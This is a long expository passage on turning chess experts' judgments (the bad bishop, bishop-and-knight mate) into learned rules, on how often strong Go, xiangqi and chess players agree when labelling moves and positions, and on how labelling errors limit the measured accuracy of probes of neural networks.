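### The definition and the experts' first rules

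Guid starts from a definition of a bad bishop that John Watson describes as traditional in *Secrets of Modern Chess Strategy* (1999). A bishop is bad if it is on the same colour squares as its own pawns, because the pawns restrict its mobility and it does not defend the squares in front of them. Watson adds that the pawns on the d- and e-files, the two central columns of the board, matter most in the middlegame, followed by those on the c- and f-files. The other pawns hardly matter until the endgame.

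The experts were Jana Krivec, a woman grandmaster, and Guid, a FIDE master. They first tried to write rules by hand, using only quantities that the engine Crafty already computes. Three of these seemed relevant: a penalty for the player's own pawns on the bishop's colour, a fixed value for the square the bishop stands on, and the number of squares it attacks.

None of the three captures the concept well. Guid's example is a black bishop shut in behind pawns on e6 and d5. If those pawns stood on g6 and h7 instead, and a black rook stood on d7, the bishop would no longer be bad. But Crafty would score it lower than before, because the pawn penalty ignores where the pawns are and would stay the same, while the bishop would attack one square fewer.

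Krivec and Guid wrote three rules, for different numbers of black pawns. Each classified a bishop as bad if the pawn penalty was above one threshold and the mobility below another. They then judged Black's only bishop in 200 middlegame positions from real games, and considered it bad in 80 and not bad in 120. Their own rules matched these verdicts in only 59% of the positions, while answering "not bad" every time would have matched 60%.

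The 59% is not a fair estimate of how the rules would do on ordinary positions. The group used the rules to select positions from a large database and deliberately included many with bishops that the rules classified as bad, expecting to disagree with many of those classifications. In an ordinary sample, the rules would probably classify more bishops as not bad, and most of those classifications might well be correct.

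A fairer figure from the same numbers is that the experts agreed with only about half of the rules' "bad" classifications. The rules made 82 errors. If they missed *m* of the 80 bad bishops, they found 80 − *m* and wrongly classified 82 − *m* others as bad, and these two numbers are nearly equal whatever *m* is. Including more positions that the rules classify as bad would not change the proportion, as long as the added positions were typical. Software that relied on these rules would therefore be wrong about half the times it called a bishop bad.

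### Judging a bishop "statically"

The experts also had to judge the bishops in a way that Guid calls "slightly counter-intuitive" for a chess player. The group wanted a static feature, which describes the position as it stands, because the engine's search would later work out whether a blocked bishop could escape. Players normally look ahead, and would hardly mention the problem if Black could free the bishop by pushing a pawn next move.

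The experts settled on three criteria for a bad bishop:

1. Improving or exchanging it would notably change the evaluation in its owner's favour.
2. The pawn structure, especially the owner's, notably limits its chances of taking an active part in the game.
3. Its mobility is limited, or is not important for the evaluation.

The group thought these criteria gave sensible verdicts and agreed with the traditional definition. But the first criterion depends on how the evaluation would change if the bishop were better placed or gone, which is itself a positional judgment. The criteria therefore made the question more precise, but an expert still had to answer it.

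### Explaining one position at a time

The group then used three ordinary learning methods to derive rules from the 200 labelled positions, using only Crafty's features. These rules matched the experts' verdicts in 71% to 80% of cases. They had an advantage over the handwritten rules because they were learned from the labels, while the experts had chosen their thresholds before labelling the positions. Even so, they were too inaccurate for a program that comments on games.

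The next step was argument-based machine learning, in which an expert explains single examples and the program has to use the explanations in its rules. Možina illustrates the method with a program that learned to classify animals from a table of their features. It had trouble with the tortoise, so the researchers told it that the tortoise is a reptile because it has a backbone and lays eggs. Birds and many fish also have backbones and lay eggs, so this explanation would fail as a general rule. The program kept both conditions and added two more from the data, that the animal has no feathers and does not live in water. The researchers only had to give a relevant reason for the tortoise, not a complete rule for reptiles.

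For the bad bishop, the procedure went as follows:

1. The program learns a set of rules from the labelled positions.
2. It looks for a position that the rules get wrong. If there is none, the procedure stops.
3. If the rules have missed a bad bishop, the experts explain why that bishop is bad. If they have classified a good bishop as bad, the program finds the rule responsible and picks a bad bishop that only this rule covers. The experts explain why that one is bad, using reasons that do not apply to the good one.
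4. If the existing features cannot express the explanation, the experts add a new one, called an attribute, or improve an old one. They may also decide that they misjudged the bishop and change its label.
5. The program learns a new set of rules, and the cycle repeats.

The explanation for the first problem position was that many black pawns stood on the bishop's colour and the central ones limited it most. The experts made a table that weights each pawn by its square. A pawn on d5 counts 24, one on e6 counts 16 and one on a6 counts 2. The weights are based on Watson's remark about central pawns, but the experts chose the numbers themselves.

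In a later exchange, the experts said that a bishop was bad because the pawns left it only one square to move to, and they gave "limited mobility" as the argument. The program found a counter-example, a bishop with limited mobility that the experts had labelled not bad. Comparing the two positions, they noticed that the second bishop had no bad pawns in front of it, meaning pawns on squares of the bishop's own colour. They changed the argument to "limited mobility and bad pawns ahead".

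The experts could probably have stated this condition at the start, since it is close to Watson's definition. But nothing in the first position made them think of it, and they stated it only when the contrasting case prompted them to.

The process ended after 14 rounds with seven rules, none of which wrongly classified any of the 120 other bishops as bad. The table compares the learning methods before and after the experts added their new attributes. Each method learned from nine tenths of the positions and classified the remaining tenth, and this was repeated until every position had been classified. Precision is the share of "bad" classifications that the experts agreed with.

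| Method | Accuracy, Crafty's features | Precision, Crafty's features | Accuracy, new attributes added | Precision, new attributes added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | 71% | 64% | 85% | 85% |
| Logistic regression | 80% | 76% | 89% | 91% |
| Ordinary rule learning | 73% | 75% | 91% | 94% |
| Rule learning with arguments | – | – | 94% | 96% |

Most of the improvement came from the attributes, which raised the accuracy of ordinary rule learning from 73% to 91%. The arguments added another three points, or about six positions out of 200. The experts therefore contributed mainly by identifying what to measure. They found it harder to combine the measurements, which the programs did well without their help.

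### A second run with separate test positions

One weakness of the 94% figure is that the experts designed the attributes while looking at positions from the same 200 that the researchers used for testing, so the test positions were not really new. Možina, Guid and colleagues avoided this in *Fighting Knowledge Acquisition Bottleneck with Argument Based Machine Learning* (2008) by using 100 positions for learning and the other 100 for testing.

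The program's accuracy on the test positions rose from 72% to 95% after the experts explained eight problem positions, which led to seven arguments and five new attributes. Možina reports that the experts' handwritten rules scored 56% on the same test. With only 100 test positions, the true accuracy of the final rules could plausibly be from about 89% to 98%, but the improvement is too large to be due to chance.

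In one case, the experts called a bishop bad because its own pawns blocked both of its diagonals. The program produced a counter-example that they had labelled not bad, and they explained that this bishop, together with the queen, might create serious threats against the enemy king. The researchers found this reason entirely relevant, but expressing it would have required several very sophisticated attributes. The program moved on to another counter-example, and the reason never entered the rules.

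The experts could say why that bishop was not bad, so this part of their knowledge was not tacit in the strict sense. But to apply their reason, another person would have to judge whether the threats were serious, which takes much the same skill as judging the bishop. The reason is also dynamic, since it concerns what Black might do next, so the experts had apparently not managed to judge every bishop statically.

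### What 94% agreement leaves open

The final rules reproduce the verdicts of Krivec and Guid, both co-authors of the study, who supplied the labels, explained the problem positions, and judged that the finished rules matched their understanding of the concept. No independent panel labelled the positions, so the results cannot show how often other masters would agree with the rules or with Krivec and Guid.

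The experts could also raise the score by deciding that a label was wrong when the rules disagreed with it. This is a sensible way to correct careless mistakes, and the rules may well have exposed some, but it means that the rules and the labels could move towards each other. Guid does not report how many labels changed. There are 80 bad bishops among the 200 in the thesis and 78 in the conference paper, so at least two labels differ if both used the same positions. The experts reconsidered a label only when the rules conflicted with it, so any mistaken label that the rules agreed with would have gone unnoticed.

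High accuracy is also weak evidence that the experts' reasons were the basis of their verdicts. Možina tested the learning method with deliberately false arguments and found that they did not make its rules worse. The program can apparently make up for a bad reason by learning from the data, so accurate rules could contain reasons that played no part in the experts' judgment.

Other strong players might draw the line elsewhere. The book that supplied the traditional definition also argues that modern players have freed themselves from general rules and judge each position concretely. Lund (2014), in *The Secret Life of Bad Bishops*, finds the usual views of good and bad bishops "slightly simplified and misleading". Lund calls many of these bishops "double-edged" because they may turn out good or bad depending on which other pieces remain. Two titled players who read the manuscript said they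 kept thinking "Now the bishop MUST be bad" where Lund withheld the label, but they gradually got used to Lund's way of thinking. This suggests that reading a single book can change how a player uses the term.

A bad bishop does not always mean a bad position either. After the remark about knowing one on sight, Colovic shows a bishop that "cannot be worse than this" in a completely equal position. Black went on to win, and the bishop helped deliver checkmate. Players also say that bad bishops defend good pawns, a saying that ArnieChipmunk's review of Lund's book attributes to the grandmaster Mihai Suba. Even with a perfect rule for bad bishops, players would still have to judge who stands better.

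The bad bishop may also be one of the easier concepts to turn into rules, since it depends largely on pawns, which a program can count and locate. Guid's thesis leaves for future work the concepts it describes as fuzzier, such as space advantage, pressure on the king and harmony among the pieces.

### Instructions for bishop and knight

The same group used a similar procedure for an ending in which a king, bishop and knight must checkmate a lone king. Players consider it the hardest elementary checkmate, and a grandmaster failed to win it in a German league game in 2001. White can force mate only in a corner of the bishop's colour, so the defender heads for the other corners.

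Tablebases are hard to learn from. Roycroft spent a year studying the tablebase for two bishops against a knight and still could not reliably win that ending. Guid's group therefore wanted goals that a club player could remember, such as driving the king towards the correct corner.

The program suggested a goal for a given position and used the tablebase to check whether achieving it brought checkmate closer. In one position, its goal of pushing the black king towards the edge did not work well. The expert, a FIDE master, thought that White should instead build a barrier around the king and then shrink the area behind it, so the group added an attribute for the size of that area. The program then presented the slowest move that fitted the new goal, which led to mate in ten moves, while the best move led to mate in eight. When asked, the expert said that a student who played the slower move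 would not deserve correction, because people usually win by reaching one intermediate goal after another, even if this takes longer.

The result was a ranked list of ten goals and a fallback, and a player always pursues the highest goal that is currently achievable. The group tested the list by having a program follow it from 100 random starting positions against perfect defence. The program looked six plies ahead and checkmated every time, in 32 moves on average when it chose the quickest way to achieve each goal and in 38 when it chose the slowest. Three well-known engines limited to the same depth failed in all 100 positions.

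These instructions thus passed a test that did not depend on the expert's opinion, and no such test was possible for the bad bishop. The test shows that the goals are enough for a computer that calculates three moves ahead without mistakes. Three chess teachers found the instructions suitable for teaching, but the group did not test them on students, and Guid acknowledges that the value of the approach had yet to be proven.

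Guid also reports that at the outset the expert could not have given such precise instructions and was unaware of some of the important concepts that ended up in them. The expert may have been using those concepts without noticing, in which case the procedure put tacit knowledge into words, or may have first learned them from the program's examples. The group did not test the expert's play beforehand, so the study does not show which explanation is right.

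The bad bishop study has the same ambiguity. Možina (2018), in *Arguments in Interactive Machine Learning*, writes that experts cannot supply all the relevant knowledge in advance and need to see some machine learning results first. Those results may remind them of what they know, but may also change what they think. The group could have checked which happened by having Krivec and Guid label a fresh set of positions before the procedure and again afterwards. If many labels had changed, the final rules would describe a concept that the two experts had partly formed during the procedure.

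## How often strong players agree with one another

Other masters might label the bishops differently from Krivec and Guid, and the only way to find out is to have several strong players judge the same positions separately. Researchers have done this for Go and Chinese chess. Chess players have published hundreds of thousands of verdicts, but there is much less research on how closely those verdicts agree.

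### Three players look for the same mistakes

Ikeda, Viennot and Sato (2016), in *Detection and Labeling of Bad Moves for Coaching Go*, needed examples from human teachers to train a program that coaches amateurs by pointing out their bad moves and saying what is wrong with them. Eight intermediate players, from about 7 kyu to 1 dan, played 108 handicap games against a program on a 13×13 board. Three strong amateurs, about 4 to 7 dan on the online server KGS, then marked about 5 to 10 of the human player's moves in each game as bad and chose a reason for each from a list of ten.

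Each of 102 games was reviewed by only one of the three. All three, whom Ikeda and colleagues call A, B and C, marked the other six games, in which the human players made 244 moves. The table compares A's marks with B's and counts every unmarked move as good.

| | B: good | B: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: good | 180 | 27 | 207 |
| A: bad | 24 | 13 | 37 |
| Total | 204 | 40 | 244 |

A and B gave the same verdict on 193 of the 244 moves, or 79%, but 180 of those were moves that neither marked as bad. B marked only 13 of the 37 moves that A called bad. Someone who marked no moves, without looking at the games, would have agreed with B on 204 moves, or 84%.

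### Cohen's kappa, step by step

Raw agreement is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other, because two judges who both usually give the common answer will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement we would expect if each judge gave out the same number of "good" and "bad" verdicts at random. For A and B the calculation goes as follows:

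1. The observed agreement is (180 + 13) / 244 = 0.791.
2. A marks 37 of 244 moves as bad and B marks 40, so by chance both would mark the same move with probability 37/244 × 40/244 = 0.025.
3. By chance both would call a move good with probability 207/244 × 204/244 = 0.709.
4. The chance agreement is therefore 0.025 + 0.709 = 0.734.
5. Kappa is (0.791 − 0.734) / (1 − 0.734) = 0.21.

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so A and B were about a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The person who marks nothing has a kappa of 0.

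Kappa also depends on how common each answer is. If A and B had each called half the moves bad and still agreed on 79%, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.58. Kappas are therefore best compared only between tasks with similar proportions of each answer, and alongside the raw counts.

### The F-measure

Ikeda and colleagues used another statistic, the F-measure, which ignores the moves that neither player marked. Suppose that B's marks are correct. A's precision, P, is the share of A's marks that B also made, which is 13/37 or 0.351. A's recall, R, is the share of B's marks that A also made, which is 13/40 or 0.325. The F-measure combines the two:

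F = 2PR / (P + R) = 0.338

The F-measure equals twice the number of shared marks divided by the total number of marks, which here is 26/77. The result is the same whichever set of marks is treated as correct, so the F-measure can describe agreement even when nobody knows who is right.

The paper gives full counts only for the pair A and B, but its totals and F-measures are enough to work out the counts for the other pairs. C marked 40 moves, the same number as B.

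| Pair | Moves both marked | Moves only one marked | Raw agreement | F-measure for bad moves | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 13 | 51 | 79% | 0.338 | 0.21 |
| B and C | 21 | 38 | 84% | 0.525 | 0.43 |
| C and A | 17 | 43 | 82% | 0.442 | 0.34 |
| Average | 17 | 44 | 82% | 0.435 | 0.33 |

On average, then, when one strong player marked a move as bad, another marked it too a little less than half the time. The three players marked 77 different moves between them. All three marked 11 of these, exactly two marked 18, and only one marked each of the other 48. If the players had chosen at random, we would expect all three to mark the same move only about once, so they were clearly noticing some of the same mistakes.

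The low F-measure doesn't necessarily mean that the players disagreed about which moves were bad. Each had a quota and marked about 6.5 moves per game. Suppose each game contained 15 moves that equally deserved criticism, and each player picked 6.5 of them at random. Two players would then share 2.8 marks per game on average, which gives an F-measure of 0.43, even though all three players would have accepted every mark as fair. All three would also have marked about 7 of the same moves across all the games. They actually marked 11, so some mistakes probably stood out. A better test would have asked each player for a verdict on every move.

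### Agreeing that a move is bad but not why

The ten reasons fell into five groups: bad local shape, too little gain, distance from the important part of the board, tactical miscalculation, and a last group for passive moves, moves that strengthened White, and any other reason. For moves that at least two players had marked, the F-measure for the choice of group averaged 0.483, which roughly means that two players chose the same group about half the time.

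The 48% agreement on reasons is higher than the 0.435 for marking bad moves, but the two figures have different baselines. Among the 873 marked moves, the five groups of reasons occurred 228, 228, 212, 98 and 107 times. Two players who chose reasons at random with these frequencies would match 22% of the time. Correcting the 48% for chance agreement gives a kappa of about 0.33, the same as the average for marking bad moves. The estimate is rough because only 29 moves had marks from two or more players.

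Some of the disagreement comes from having to choose a single reason. A small defensive move in a quiet corner gains little, is far from the fighting and is passive, so three teachers could each give a different reason and all be right.

Anyone who wants labels for both which moves are bad and why has to multiply the two agreement rates. If a second player marks about 44% of the moves that the first one marked, and gives the same reason for about 48% of those, the two will agree on both the move and the reason for only about one in five of the first player's marks.

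### What a professional thought of the marks

Ikeda and colleagues also trained programs to mark bad moves and give reasons, then had a professional 6-dan score the results. The professional received the six games four times, once with each player's marks and once with the programs', without knowing who or what had made each set. A score of 100 meant the marks were as good as a professional coach's, 90 meant they were as good as a 6-dan amateur coach's, and 70 meant they had some problems but were still valuable to an intermediate player.

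| Source of the marks | Average score for marking bad moves | Average score for reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Player A | 81.7 | 80.0 |
| Player B | 80.8 | 81.7 |
| Player C | 80.8 | 84.2 |
| Programs | 74.2 | 76.7 |

A and B marked 64 different moves between them and agreed on only 13, yet the professional scored their choices almost equally. This fits the idea that the games contained more bad moves than anyone had room to mark. Low agreement between teachers therefore doesn't show that either is a poor teacher.

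The scores for individual games varied more. Player A's choices earned 60 in one game and 90 in the next, and in some games the programs outscored one of the players. Some of this variation may come from the scoring, since only one professional scored the choices and did so only once.

### Go shapes and Chinese chess

The year before, Ikeda, Viennot and another colleague had studied a more local judgment, how players name the shape a move makes with the stones around it. One such name is *hane*, for a move that bends around an enemy stone. Strong amateurs chose names from a list of 71 terms and agreed about 82% of the time. With so many names to choose from, chance can't explain much of this agreement. Even if a few very common names raised chance agreement to 30%, kappa would be 0.74.

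A shape's name depends mostly on the nearby stones, and a program that used local patterns matched the most popular name about as often as the humans agreed. Whether a move is bad also depends on the rest of the board and on what the teacher thinks the student should learn.

Zhou (2024), in *Detection and labeling of bad moves for coaching Chinese chess*, repeated the bad-move study with xiangqi, or Chinese chess. One coach marked bad moves in 100 games between less experienced players, and two others marked 20 of those games. The coaches' explanations fell into about 16 kinds, which Zhou merged into five groups.

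In Zhou's detailed results, the coaches' agreement on bad moves averaged an F-measure of 0.406, slightly below the Go players' 0.435. Zhou remarks that only around 40% of the bad moves one coach pointed out were also on another's list, and kappa comes to about 0.3. The abstract gives the F-measure for bad moves as 0.837, nearly twice the figure for Go, but that is the average over good and bad moves, weighted by how common each is. The corresponding average in Go is 0.820.

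| Judgment | Options | Reported agreement | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of a Go shape | 71 | 82% | 0.74 if chance agreement is 30% |
| Bad move in Go | 2 | F = 0.435 | 0.33 |
| Reason a Go move is bad | 5 | F = 0.483 | 0.33 |
| Bad move in xiangqi | 2 | F = 0.406 | 0.3 |
| Reason a xiangqi move is bad | 5 | F = 0.497 | unknown |

In the table, players agree less about the quality of a move than about local shape. They agree about why a move is bad roughly as well as they agree about quality, at least for moves they have already agreed are bad. The xiangqi figure for reasons comes from only two games with 127 moves, so it is weak evidence either way.

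A licensed xiangqi coach also scored the three coaches' marks and those of Zhou's programs on ten new games, without knowing who had made them. For marking bad moves, the coaches averaged between 3.83 and 4.16 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the program got 4.07. As in Go, teachers who often chose different moves received similar scores.

### Published verdicts in chess

Chess players have argued longest about the starting position. François-André Philidor, the leading player of the eighteenth century, thought that moving first should be enough for White to win. Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion, wrote in 1889 that all experts now accepted a draw as the proper result. From 1939 the American master Weaver Adams argued for over twenty years that White wins by advancing the king's pawn two squares. In 1999 Hans Berliner, an International Master, also claimed a winning advantage for White,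 but by advancing the queen's pawn.

Almost all strong players today agree with Steinitz that the starting position is equal with perfect play. Many of them would still call it slightly better for White, who scores about 55% in large collections of games. These judgments are different steps on the seven-step scale, but both are reasonable, because "equal" describes the result of perfect play and "slightly better" describes the results players usually get.

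Verdicts can also differ because one annotator knows something another didn't. In 2007 the grandmasters Kiril Georgiev and Atanas Kolev judged that the Poisoned Pawn Variation, a sharp opening line, leads to a draw with best play. White players later won several high-level games with a different tenth move. In 2013 the grandmaster Zaven Andriasyan agreed that the old move leads to a draw but thought the other gives both sides chances.

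Besides the seven steps, annotators use a symbol for "unclear", and its meaning varies. Gomboc and colleagues found that in *Chess Informant*, a series of books of annotated games, it probably means that neither side has a clear advantage. In *Nunn's Chess Openings* it can be read as "equal", and elsewhere it may mean only that the annotator can't or won't give an opinion. Gomboc and colleagues left out "unclear" verdicts when they used 649,698 positions from *Chess Informant* to tune a chess program.

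Their data also suggest why it is hard to compare annotators. Of the 154,902 positions that annotators called decisive for White, 99% had Black to move. Annotators usually give a verdict in favour of a player just after that player has moved, so two people annotating the same game may record their verdicts at different points.

The same data provide indirect evidence that annotators use the scale in broadly similar ways. The engine Crafty evaluated all the positions with a ten-ply search, and Gomboc and colleagues checked whether it ranked each pair of positions in the same order as the annotators did. Excluding ties, the orders matched for 88% of the pairs. This would be unlikely if each annotator gave the symbols a different meaning. But over a third of the verdicts were decisive for one side, and almost anyone would rank a position that White is winning above one that Black is winning.

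Wirth and Fürnkranz, in *First Steps Towards Learning from Game Annotations*, looked for contradictions in 86,767 annotated chess games. They compared the marks, from "very poor" to "very good", that annotators gave to different moves from the same position. Fewer than 0.2% of the comparisons directly contradicted each other.

This figure is weak evidence of how often masters agree. A contradiction can arise only if at least two annotators have compared the same two moves, and most middle-game positions occur in only one game. Wirth and Fürnkranz don't report how many comparisons were made by more than one annotator. If only 1% were, a rate of 0.2% would mean that annotators contradicted each other in up to a fifth of the cases where they could. Annotators may also have read one another's work.

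Wirth and Fürnkranz also used verdicts on positions in a later paper, *Preference Learning from Annotated Game Databases* (2014). They compared verdicts only within the same game, because one annotator may call an advantage decisive where another calls it moderate. This precaution is sensible, but it means the comparisons can't show how much annotators differ.

### What nobody seems to have measured in chess

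Several recent studies have asked panels of chess players to judge things other than who stands better. In *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026), four players rated 1800 to 2200 on Lichess checked 50 factual claims from computer-generated chess commentary. Pairs of players agreed on 73% to 91% of the claims. If each player marked 70% of the claims as wrong, as the study's automatic judge did, chance agreement would be 58% and kappa, which corrects for chance, would run from about 0.36 to 0.79. Players thus differ noticeably even over claims they can check on the board.

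In *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), eight titled and expert players rated puzzles on six criteria, including whether the difficulty suited the recipient. *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (2024) had five players with an average online rating of 1776 rate chess commentary.

No published study appears to report how often masters agree with one another on the seven-step scale. Chassy and colleagues collected suitable data in the five-second study but compared each verdict only with the engine's. We can't work out the players' agreement from their average errors, because two world-class players who are each off by 1.17 steps on average could give identical verdicts every time or differ from each other by as much as 2.34 steps on average.

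There also seems to be no general figure for how often masters choose the same move. In the problem where Sheridan and Reingold included a familiar move that was good but not best, 8 of the 17 experts chose it. Even if the other nine all chose the same alternative, two experts picked at random would have agreed only 47% of the time. The researchers designed the position to tempt players into the familiar move, so agreement in ordinary positions may well be higher.

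There also seem to be no studies in which the same master judges the same positions twice, weeks apart, so we don't know how many masters are as inconsistent as Clara in the invented example.

### Why strong players disagree

Two players may rank positions in the same order but place the boundaries between verdicts differently. Wirth and Fürnkranz worried that one annotator's "decisive" might be another's "moderate". Such differences are easy to correct if both players judge the same positions, because one player's verdicts will be consistently stronger than the other's. In the Go study, the quota led the players to mark similar numbers of moves (37, 40 and 40), so different boundaries can't explain much of their disagreement about which moves to mark.

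Players may also disagree because they interpret the question differently. Ikeda and colleagues first tried to predict the teachers' marks from how much each move lowered the program's estimate of the player's chance of winning. The F-measure for bad moves was 0.299, and rose to 0.444 when they added eight other features, such as the quality of the local shape and the estimated lead in territory.

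The added features matter because teachers don't just look for the moves that lose the most. Ikeda and colleagues think that almost any teacher would correct an ugly shape that lowers the chance of winning by only one or two percentage points, because the student will make the same mistake again. If a player loses 4 points of a 12-point lead, a teacher will probably mention it even though the chance of winning barely changes. Teachers also tend to ignore mistakes in games that are already lost. However, some of the improvement may come from elsewhere, since the program was ranked only 3 dan on KGS, weaker than the people whose marks it was predicting.

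According to Zhou, the Go coaches whom Ikeda's group interviewed may accept a small loss if the move was a bold attempt to take control or a safe way to secure a win, but will often point out an equally small loss that reveals faulty thinking. Two coaches could therefore agree exactly on how much a move loses but disagree about whether to point it out.

Differences in style are harder to demonstrate. A player who enjoys attacking might be more optimistic about a pawn sacrifice than one who prefers endgames. Gomboc and colleagues suggest that researchers could tune a program to imitate a particular player's verdicts, but they didn't test this. In the Go study, B and C agreed with each other more than either agreed with A, which might reflect a shared style. The difference could also be chance, since B and C shared only 21 marks and A and B shared 13.

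The rest of the disagreement is error. A player may overlook a threat, misjudge a group or lose concentration, and will sometimes judge the same position differently the next day. Gomboc and colleagues mention that some chess annotators are known for being careful and others for being careless, and propose measuring how well each annotator's verdicts match an engine's.

Researchers could separate error from other causes of disagreement by asking the same players to mark the same games again after a few months. If player A's second set of marks overlapped with A's first no more than with player B's, most of the disagreement between A and B would be the kind of variation A shows from one sitting to the next, and averaging over several sittings would reduce it. If A's two sets were nearly identical, the disagreement would reflect stable differences in standards, aims or style, and more sittings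 wouldn't reduce it. Researchers would then have to decide whose judgment they wanted, or ask a more precise question.

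## What labelling errors do to a test of a network

Researchers test whether a network represents a concept by comparing a probe's answers with a strong player's labels. Where the two differ, either the probe or the player may be wrong. The player's error rate therefore limits how high any probe can score, and this limit can be calculated with simple algebra.

### From true accuracy to measured score

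Suppose each position either has the concept or lacks it, and the probe gives the correct answer with probability *a*. The labels are wrong at a rate *e*, and an error is equally likely whether the probe is right or wrong. The probe matches the label when both are right. It also matches when both are wrong, because with only two possible answers two wrong ones must be the same. So

score = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

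Take 1,000 positions, a probe that is right about 900 of them, and labels that are wrong 12% of the time. The probe matches the label on 792 of the 900 positions it gets right and on 12 of the 100 it gets wrong, so it scores 80.4%. A perfect probe scores 1 − e, or 88%, while a probe that guesses at random still scores 50%. Anyone who knows *e* can reverse the calculation:

a = (score − e) / (1 − 2e)

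*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), a paper on people checking language models' answers, gives a more general formula for reviewers who accept wrong answers and reject right ones at different rates. Correcting the score also makes it less precise. With 12% of labels wrong and a probe that is right 90% of the time, a researcher needs about three times as many positions to estimate *a* as precisely as with perfect labels.

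Random labelling errors do much less harm in training than in testing. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained probes to find concepts such as "striped" in an image network, using artificial images whose true labels they knew. When they flipped 25% of the training labels at random, the probe matched 98% of the true labels but only 75% of the labels in the set with errors. The formula predicts that a probe with 98% true accuracy would score 74% on the set with errors.

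Models of human judges can also outperform the judges. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a study by Lewis Goldberg in which 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality tests. Goldberg fitted a simple statistical model to each clinician's diagnoses. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians because they applied the same policy every time. A probe trained on a master's labels might likewise become more accurate than the master, but a test against those labels would count the improvement as error.

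### Estimating the error rate from two players

If two players label the same positions, their agreement gives an estimate of *e*. Suppose that both are wrong at the same rate and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e)

The Go players A and B agreed on 79% of 244 moves, which gives an *e* of about 0.12. A perfect detector of bad moves would therefore score about 88% against either player's marks. A program that always answers "good" scores about 84%, only four points lower.

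Chance variation is larger than that. With 244 moves, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 74% to 84%, which puts the ceiling between 85% and 91%. So a score of 86% might come from a perfect detector or from one that is right 94% of the time.

Balanced accuracy makes the difference easier to see. It is the average of the share of moves labelled bad that the detector flags and the share of moves labelled good that it does not flag. The table uses the estimate of 0.12.

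| Measure | Always answering "good" | Perfect detector |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84% | 88% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 64% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.39 |

Researchers should report balanced accuracy or kappa beside plain accuracy, since both expose a detector that always gives the most common answer. They should also compare the result with the ceiling set by labelling errors. In this example, a balanced accuracy of 64% is the highest a detector can reach without copying the players' mistakes, even though it looks low.

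The perfect detector's balanced accuracy is so low because an error rate of 0.12 for good and bad moves alike implies that only about 13 of the 244 moves were really bad. Each player would have marked about 11 of these and 27 good moves. This is hard to believe, because the professional who scored the marks thought them quite useful. More likely, the players' quota made them leave many bad moves unmarked. The counts for A and B fit equally well if neither ever marked a good move, 114 moves were bad, and each player marked a third of them. A perfect detector's accuracy would then be only 69%, below the 84% for always answering "good". We can't tell from two sets of marks which description is right.

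### What more labellers add

If three players label each position and the researcher takes the majority, the label is wrong only when at least two of them are wrong:

3e²(1 − e) + e³

If three players label each position and each is wrong 12% of the time, independently of the others, the majority label is wrong about 4% of the time. A network that was always right would then score about 96%, compared with 88% against one player's labels. With five players, the majority is wrong about 1.4% of the time.

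Researchers can also have someone check a sample of the labels. *TamilEOT* (2026) did this for a program that detects when a telephone speaker has finished. Each recording had labels from two sources, and a listener checked 197 clips. The labels were right 99.3% of the time where the sources agreed and 93.5% where they differed, which gave an accuracy ceiling of 97.1% for the whole test set. The best program scored 86%, so label errors did not limit its score. The listener also made mistakes, and changed three verdicts after hearing the clips again. For chess positions, a stronger panel with plenty of time could check a sample in the same way.

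A ceiling is misleading if it comes from the same labels that the researcher uses to score the program. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026), a study of emotion labels, avoids this by splitting the annotators of each item into two groups, one to estimate the ceiling and the other to score the program. If a program clearly beats the ceiling, the likely reasons are a ceiling set too low, test labels that leaked into training, or a mismatch between the procedures for estimating the ceiling and scoring the program.

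### Errors that experts share

Majority voting usually corrects one player's slip, but it can't correct a mistake that all the players make. Suppose a textbook rule gives the wrong label for 8% of positions and every player follows it. On the other 92%, each player errs independently 4% of the time. Each player is then wrong about 12% of the time, as before, but a majority of three is wrong 8.4% of the time, instead of the 4% it would be if all their errors were independent. Even a majority of a hundred players would be wrong 8% of the time.

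Any two of these players agree on 93% of positions. From this the formula gives an error rate of just under 4%, a third of the true rate, because it detects only slips and misses the errors the players share.

A probe that is right about every position scores 91.6% against the majority's labels, while a probe that has learned the textbook rule, and is wrong about 8% of positions, scores 99.6%. The test ranks the worse probe higher, and collecting more labels from similar players would not change that.

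Schmalwasser and colleagues found this kind of failure when they replaced random errors with systematic ones. They took labels from two image-recognition models, CLIP and DINOv3, whose mistakes depended on what was in the image. The probes matched 79% and 85% of these labels, more than the probe trained on random errors did, but only 56% and 58% of the true ones. Random errors largely cancel out in training because they are unrelated to the network's activations. Experts' mistakes are probably related to the activations, since a misleading rule about pawns depends on where the pawns are, which a chess network's activations represent.

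The same reversal occurs in ordinary benchmarks. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels in ten test sets were wrong. On the mislabelled images, the image classifier NASNet could look better than the smaller ResNet-18 when scored against the original labels, but it did worse once people had corrected the labels. The larger model had learned to reproduce the labelling mistakes.

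Experts have many reasons to err together. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, list similar training, shared methods and access to the same information. They also quote a formula for how many independent experts a group is worth. If *J* experts give numerical estimates and their errors correlate at ρ, the group is worth

J / [1 + (J − 1)ρ]

independent experts. With a correlation of 0.5, three masters are worth one and a half, and no number of masters is worth more than two.

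Their model suggests that experts can agree closely without having learned from the same teachers. Agreement depends mostly on how strongly the cues are correlated. If the side with more space usually also has the more active pieces, a master who cares mainly about space and one who cares mainly about activity will usually reach the same verdict. They will also make the same mistake in positions where both cues mislead. The endgame authorities who accepted the 1851 verdict on two bishops against a knight were an extreme case of shared error, because most of them had simply inherited that verdict.

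### Estimating each labeller's errors without the truth

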